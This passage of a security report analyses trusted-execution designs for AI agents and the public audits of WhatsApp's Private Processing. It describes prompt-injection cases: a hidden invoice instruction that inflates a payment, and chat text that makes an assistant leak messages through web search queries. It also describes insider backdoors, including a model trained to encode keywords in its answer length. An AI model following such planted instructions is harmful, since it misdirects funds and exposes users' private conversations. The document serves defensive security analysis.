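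The AgenTEE tests ran on a prototype board because no commercial hardware supported Arm's design. A chatbot query to a 1-billion-parameter model took 290 seconds, compared with 278 in ordinary processes. Across all the tests, complete queries took at most 5.14 per cent longer, although the model's part of the work took up to 6.57 per cent longer. These figures cover only the exchange between agent and model, not calls to an outside application. The researchers did not run any attacks. AgenTEE relies on the phone's ordinary operating system to deliver the user's request, so malware there could change a payment request before it reached the agent.

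| System | What it adds | What its developers tested | What it leaves outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttestMCP | Server certificates and authenticated messages | 847 attack scenarios on three models | Malicious but certified servers; hardware attestation |
| Omega | Policy checks and attested agents | Five kinds of attack on stand-in tools; speed | Physical attacks, side channels and correct choice of policy |
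| KNOX | Exact plans and evidence for regulators | 400 cases on simulated tools; speed | Physical attacks, side channels and tasks that nobody can plan in advance |
| CAEC | Shared memory between attested realms | Speed and memory use on prototypes | Content of messages; physical attacks and side channels |
| AgenTEE | Separate realms for agent, model and applications | Speed on a prototype board | The user's operating system; physical attacks and side channels |

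Each system's developers also chose its tests, which is normal for a prototype. The results show that the mechanisms can work with tolerable overhead, but not how the systems would withstand an attacker who knew the rules and looked for a permitted way to do harm. The attack rates were measured on particular models and prompts, and tests with stand-in tools cannot show how a real bank's server would handle an order that arrives late, twice or in an unexpected form.

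### A permitted but wrong payment

Supporters of Omega's approach can argue in response to EchoLeak that a TEE should protect a policy as well as an agent. If the policy check runs inside the CVM, neither the host operator nor a manipulated model can switch it off, and any damage stays within the policy's limits.

This works well against a forged invoice from a stranger. The stranger's account is not on the approved list in the policy given earlier, so the orchestrator blocks the payment even if the model requests it. A similar rule could limit search queries to the names of known suppliers, which would prevent the agent from sending contract terms to the search engine.

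Suppose Ellis Tooling, an approved supplier, is owed $480 but hides an instruction in its invoice telling the agent to pay $4,800. The agent proposes a single transfer of $4,800 to the supplier's usual account through the bank's payment server. The transfer meets every condition in the policy, so the payment goes through. The attestation report is valid and the log accurately records the transfer as authorized, although the amount is wrong.

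If the policy caps total payments at $10,000 a month, the company still cannot lose more than that in a month, provided the host cannot roll back the running total. Lower limits would reduce the possible loss but block more legitimate invoices.

Asking the clerk to confirm each payment could catch the error, but only if the clerk sees the real amount and compares it with something other than the invoice. Omega's confirmation rule specifies only the function, "transfer". Maloyan and Namiot warn that people who see many such requests may approve them out of habit.

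A better check would compare the payment with a purchase order that the supplier cannot edit. The policy would then require

amount ≤ amount still owed on the purchase order

and would reject $4,800 against an order for $480. The orchestrator would have to get the order from the company's purchasing system instead of the agent's memory, where a forged letter could have changed it. Even then, the supplier could charge the full $480 for goods it never delivered, unless the policy also checked a delivery record. A TEE can ensure that these checks run as written, but the company has to decide which records to trust.

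## Audits of deployed private AI services

Apple, Google and Meta already run services that send private requests from people's phones to AI models in protected hardware, whereas Omega, KNOX and the other prototypes have no customers. Google and Meta have hired outside auditors, whose reports are public.

In these services, the company providing the AI also operates the host. Meta's servers cannot read WhatsApp messages, because WhatsApp encrypts them between users' phones. But a phone cannot run a large model, so a user who wants a summary of a long group chat has to send the text to Meta. The TEE is meant to keep Meta's own staff from reading it.

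### Three services

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), which the company last updated in October 2026, describes the path of a request:

1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, a token that proves it belongs to a genuine WhatsApp user without revealing which one.
2. It contacts Meta through a relay that belongs to another company, Fastly. The relay removes the phone's internet address.
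3. A gateway at Meta checks the token and picks a server.
4. The phone opens an attested TLS connection to a confidential virtual machine (CVM) on that server, called the orchestrator.
5. The orchestrator passes the text to other CVMs, which run the models on NVIDIA H100 GPUs, and returns the answer.

The trust boundary encloses the confidential virtual machines and their GPUs. The relay, the gateway and the rest of Meta's network are outside it and handle only encrypted text.

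The CVMs keep no messages after a request. The orchestrator has no database, so the phone resends the earlier conversation with each new question. Meta has also turned off KV cache reuse between requests, which removes the signal that prompt-cache attacks depend on.

Meta promises eligible researchers the software that runs in the CVMs, but it keeps the model weights and system prompts private. Users can export a record of what their phone sent, along with the attestation evidence.

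Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models on the company's own chips, Tensor Processing Units. eWEEK's *Google’s Private AI Compute Mirrors Apple’s Approach to Secure Cloud AI* reports that phones connect to the service through remote attestation and end-to-end encryption, and likens it to Apple's Private Cloud Compute. For the first release, Google cited an outside auditor's approval of the design and planned to let outsiders verify more later.

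### Who looked, and for how long

Six consultants from Trail of Bits examined Meta's service in February 2025. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports 12 engineer-weeks of work: two on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the application code. The consultants had the source code and access to running machines, and later spent five engineer-days checking Meta's fixes.

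| Severity | Resolved | Partly resolved | Unresolved | All findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Medium | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Informational | 5 | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 16 | 4 | 8 | 28 |

A second firm, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days on the same service in the first half of 2025, nearly twice as long as the first firm. Its report, *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), lists 21 findings. Meta fixed 16, left one low-risk finding open and accepted the risk of the other four.

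NCC Group also reviewed Google's service between April and September 2025, which took 100 person-days in total (NCC Group, 2025). It worked for 20 of these on attestation and encryption between the front end and the models, and for 44 on four parts of the system, including the relay that hides users' addresses and the controls on outgoing calls. Writing the public report took 15, which leaves about 21 for the overall architecture.

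### Configuration loaded after the measurement

Because a measurement describes a CVM only at launch, files that the CVM reads afterwards can change its behaviour without changing its attestation report.

Each of Meta's CVMs read a disk image, supplied by the host, that held certificates and configuration files. One of these files set environment variables, named settings that Linux passes to a program when it starts. One of these variables makes Linux load an extra library into the program. Hess and colleagues explain that a malicious engineer could have disguised a hostile library as one of the expected files on the disk and used the variable to load it. The library would have run with full privileges and could have copied every message into the logs while phones continued to receive valid reports. Meta now accepts only a fixed list of variables, with values of at most 50 characters from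 a restricted set.

The hypervisor also supplies ACPI tables, which describe the available hardware to the operating system. These tables can contain small programs that the operating system runs during startup. In a test, the auditors added a fake device whose program wrote a marker into the CVM's memory. A hostile host could have used the same method to steal messages or keys, again without altering the measurement. Meta's new startup software compares the tables with an expected hash, which is now part of the measurement.

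Two other checks in Meta's design did not work in practice. The design called for verifying each GPU's attestation report, but the CVMs neither requested nor checked these reports, so an engineer could have installed a fake GPU that recorded everything. The CVMs did check model files and prompts against their published hashes, but when the auditors altered one of these files, the service reported an error and started anyway. Neither fault was visible in the design documents, and Meta has fixed both.

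The invoice agent would have the same weakness if it read its spending limit from an unmeasured file. The host could raise the limit from $5,000 to $500,000, and the company would still receive a valid attestation report. The limit has to be part of the measured image or reach the CVM over the attested connection.

### A public log of approved software

Meta releases a new CVM image about once a week, so a phone cannot carry a fixed list of good measurements. Instead, it accepts any measurement that Cloudflare has signed and entered in a public log.

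Software in the log may still be unsafe. Hess and colleagues describe the standard as "eventual transparency", meaning that malicious code may run for a while, provided someone is likely to discover it later. This gives an insider a reason to avoid the log or hide something in it.

Phones originally did not check which of Meta's logs a signature came from, so an engineer could have registered a malicious image in a test log that nobody monitored. Signatures also never expired, so the host could have gone back to an old image with known flaws. Trail of Bits rated the missing expiry date as informational, whereas Bakos Lang and colleagues counted it among their three most notable findings. Meta fixed both problems, and signatures on CVM images at the time expired after three weeks.

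Meta has since said that it publishes a list of revoked software every three hours and that each list's signature is valid for a day. A host that withheld the newest list could therefore keep using a revoked image for up to a day.

For model files and prompts, the log records

digest = Hash( Hash(file 1) ‖ Hash(file 2) ‖ … )

with the files in alphabetical order but without their names. An engineer could rename the files so that the CVM used the prompt for short conversations on long ones, and the digest would stay the same. Meta left this unresolved because these files contain no code. The audit's opening summary lists the flaw as resolved, but the detailed results do not.

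A backdoor in a published image may also be very hard to find. The startup software checks the operating system's files against 32-byte hashes. In Hess and colleagues' example, an engineer alters it to compare only the first 4 bytes. Those bytes have only 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values, so a computer could produce a malicious file that matches. The altered software would behave normally in every ordinary test. Outsiders would need to rebuild the image from public source code and compare it with the published one to catch such a change reliably. Meta has tightened its build process, but outsiders could not fully reproduce the images when the auditors last checked, in May 2025.

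The log itself has a weakness, because nothing ties each entry to the previous one. Cloudflare could show two researchers different histories, and they would have to compare every entry to notice. The auditors suggested

new digest = Hash( old digest ‖ new entry )

so that two people with the same latest digest would know that they had the same history. In October 2026, Meta still described "a simple log maintained by a third party".

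### Logs and crash reports

Engineers need to know when a service fails, but every log line they export crosses the trust boundary. Meta does not let its engineers log in to production CVMs. A text log can leave only if it matches a pattern on a permitted list, and that list is part of the measured image. The filter does not apply during startup, before the CVM has created the key for its connections. Crash reports leave out any part of the program's call history that the software cannot identify, because that part might contain a user's data.

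Counters, such as the number of requests or errors, leave the trusted execution environment unfiltered because they are only numbers, but they can still reveal information about users. If only one user were active, a counter of refused requests would show whether the model had refused that user. Meta relies on its engineers to review each counter for such leaks.

The auditors found another leak in the phone app. When a request failed in certain ways, the app could write the CVM's reply to its logs, which some Meta engineers could read in plain text. According to Meta's logging specification, such records last 30 or 90 days. Hess and colleagues rated the problem low severity, and Meta left it unresolved, citing code review and its general efforts to detect accidental logging. A company that filters what leaves its invoice agent's CVM should therefore also check what the clerk's laptop logs.

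### Hiding who is asking

An engineer who had broken into one of Meta's servers and wanted to read a particular person's messages would have to steer that person's requests to that server. The relay and the anonymous tokens are meant to prevent this by hiding who sent each request.

Both audits found a way to identify users even though their requests were relayed. Phones encrypted the requests with a public key fetched from Meta. If Meta had given one user a unique key, it could have traced every request encrypted with that key to that user. The token service had the same flaw. It could also have sent the target an invalid token and identified the target's request when that token failed. Phones now get the keys from Fastly, and the token service must prove that each of its replies is correct.

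Timing could still link a request to a user. Meta receives traffic at roughly 100 locations, and a phone normally connects to the nearest. An engineer could direct all requests from one location to a single data centre, then match the moment a known user fetched a token with the moment someone first used one. The engineer could test the match by sending the target a message likely to prompt a request. Meta plans to change how phones fetch tokens and expects the attack to become harder as the number of users grows.

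The arrangement also assumes that Meta does not collude with Fastly or Cloudflare. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that both companies have contracts with Meta and not with WhatsApp's users, so users ultimately depend on the two companies' fear of damaging their reputations.

In the design that Trail of Bits reviewed, requests went through the relay. By October 2026, some features used the relay only while choosing a server and then connected to that server directly, which may reveal the user's IP address to Meta. For those features, Meta relies on choosing servers at random from a pool of a minimum size.

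### Answer length and memory access

Hess and colleagues describe how engineers could train a model to add many invisible characters to its answers whenever a message contained certain keywords, then pick out the long encrypted answers on the network. The public log would not expose this, because only reviewers who sign a confidentiality agreement can examine the weights. The auditors recommended padding. Meta agreed that the impact was low and left the finding unresolved.

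The auditors also worried about the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, because the host can see which parts of its lookup table the CVM reads. The table has no secret key to vary where entries are stored, so an observer can more easily link a location to a word. The auditors did not attempt this attack, but they suggested running the tokenizer on the phone instead. Meta left the issue unresolved too, saying it would follow the research.

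### Audits compared with laboratory work

An audit can show whether a laboratory result matters to a real service. Signing keys from compromised AMD processors were already available online, and Hess and colleagues found that one of them would have worked against WhatsApp, because phones accepted any genuine AMD processor, whoever owned it. Phones also trusted the firmware version in the attestation report over the one in AMD's certificate, so old firmware with known flaws could pass as new. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that, because phones sent no nonce, an attacker who broke into one CVM once could have replayed its report indefinitely from a server anywhere.

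Meta corrected the version check and added a nonce, which stops replay attacks but not the relay attacks that Sardar and colleagues later found. It also began listing its processors' certificates in the public log, but the auditors consider that problem only partly resolved because Meta accepts each machine's identity on first contact, without proof of where the processor has been.

NCC Group and Trail of Bits both examined WhatsApp, but their findings differed, and a third team would probably have found more. Bakos Lang and colleagues at NCC Group judged hardware attacks infeasible as long as the log identified Meta's machines, but this was before Chuang and colleagues showed that someone could tap a server's memory for less than $1,000. NCC Group also found that the hypervisor could attach extra network connections to a CVM and use them to carry data out, which is not among Trail of Bits's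 28 findings. Trail of Bits excluded prompt injection, while NCC Group found that one member of a chat could plant text that might expose the conversation through a link in the summary.

Meta paid for both audits. Neither team examined Fastly's, Cloudflare's, AMD's or NVIDIA's own systems, and Trail of Bits did not attempt physical attacks. Trail of Bits says Meta would have found many of the flaws by testing how the system behaved when components failed or received malicious input. Most of the audit's attack scenarios are inferred from the code. Nobody carried them through to stealing messages, and they are not records of real incidents. The audit took place before the launch, so it cannot show whether anyone has attacked the live service.

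### What has changed since the audits

In early 2025, the service summarised chats. According to Bakos Lang and colleagues, phones sent it text messages and, on Android, captions, but no pictures or sound. The October 2026 version of Meta's paper also covers calls, media and conversations with an AI assistant. The server still has no long-term memory, but the assistant can use a web search tool, which neither audit covered.

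If a question needs current information, the model writes a search query from the user's prompt and the relevant conversation. The confidential virtual machine (CVM) sends the query in plain text to Meta's ordinary servers, which forward it to a search company. Meta removes the user's identity, shows the user each query and lets users turn the feature off. It also limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries.

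That still allows 500 characters per prompt, enough for several bank account numbers or a short message. Yet the paper states in its threat model that features "do not share any data with anyone else" and concludes that prompt injection cannot expose data to outsiders. This is hard to reconcile with web search. If the assistant read a group chat, one member could post a hidden instruction telling it to copy earlier messages into a query. That person would not see the query, but Meta and the search company would. Meta acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that the limit of five queries is partly meant to reduce this risk.
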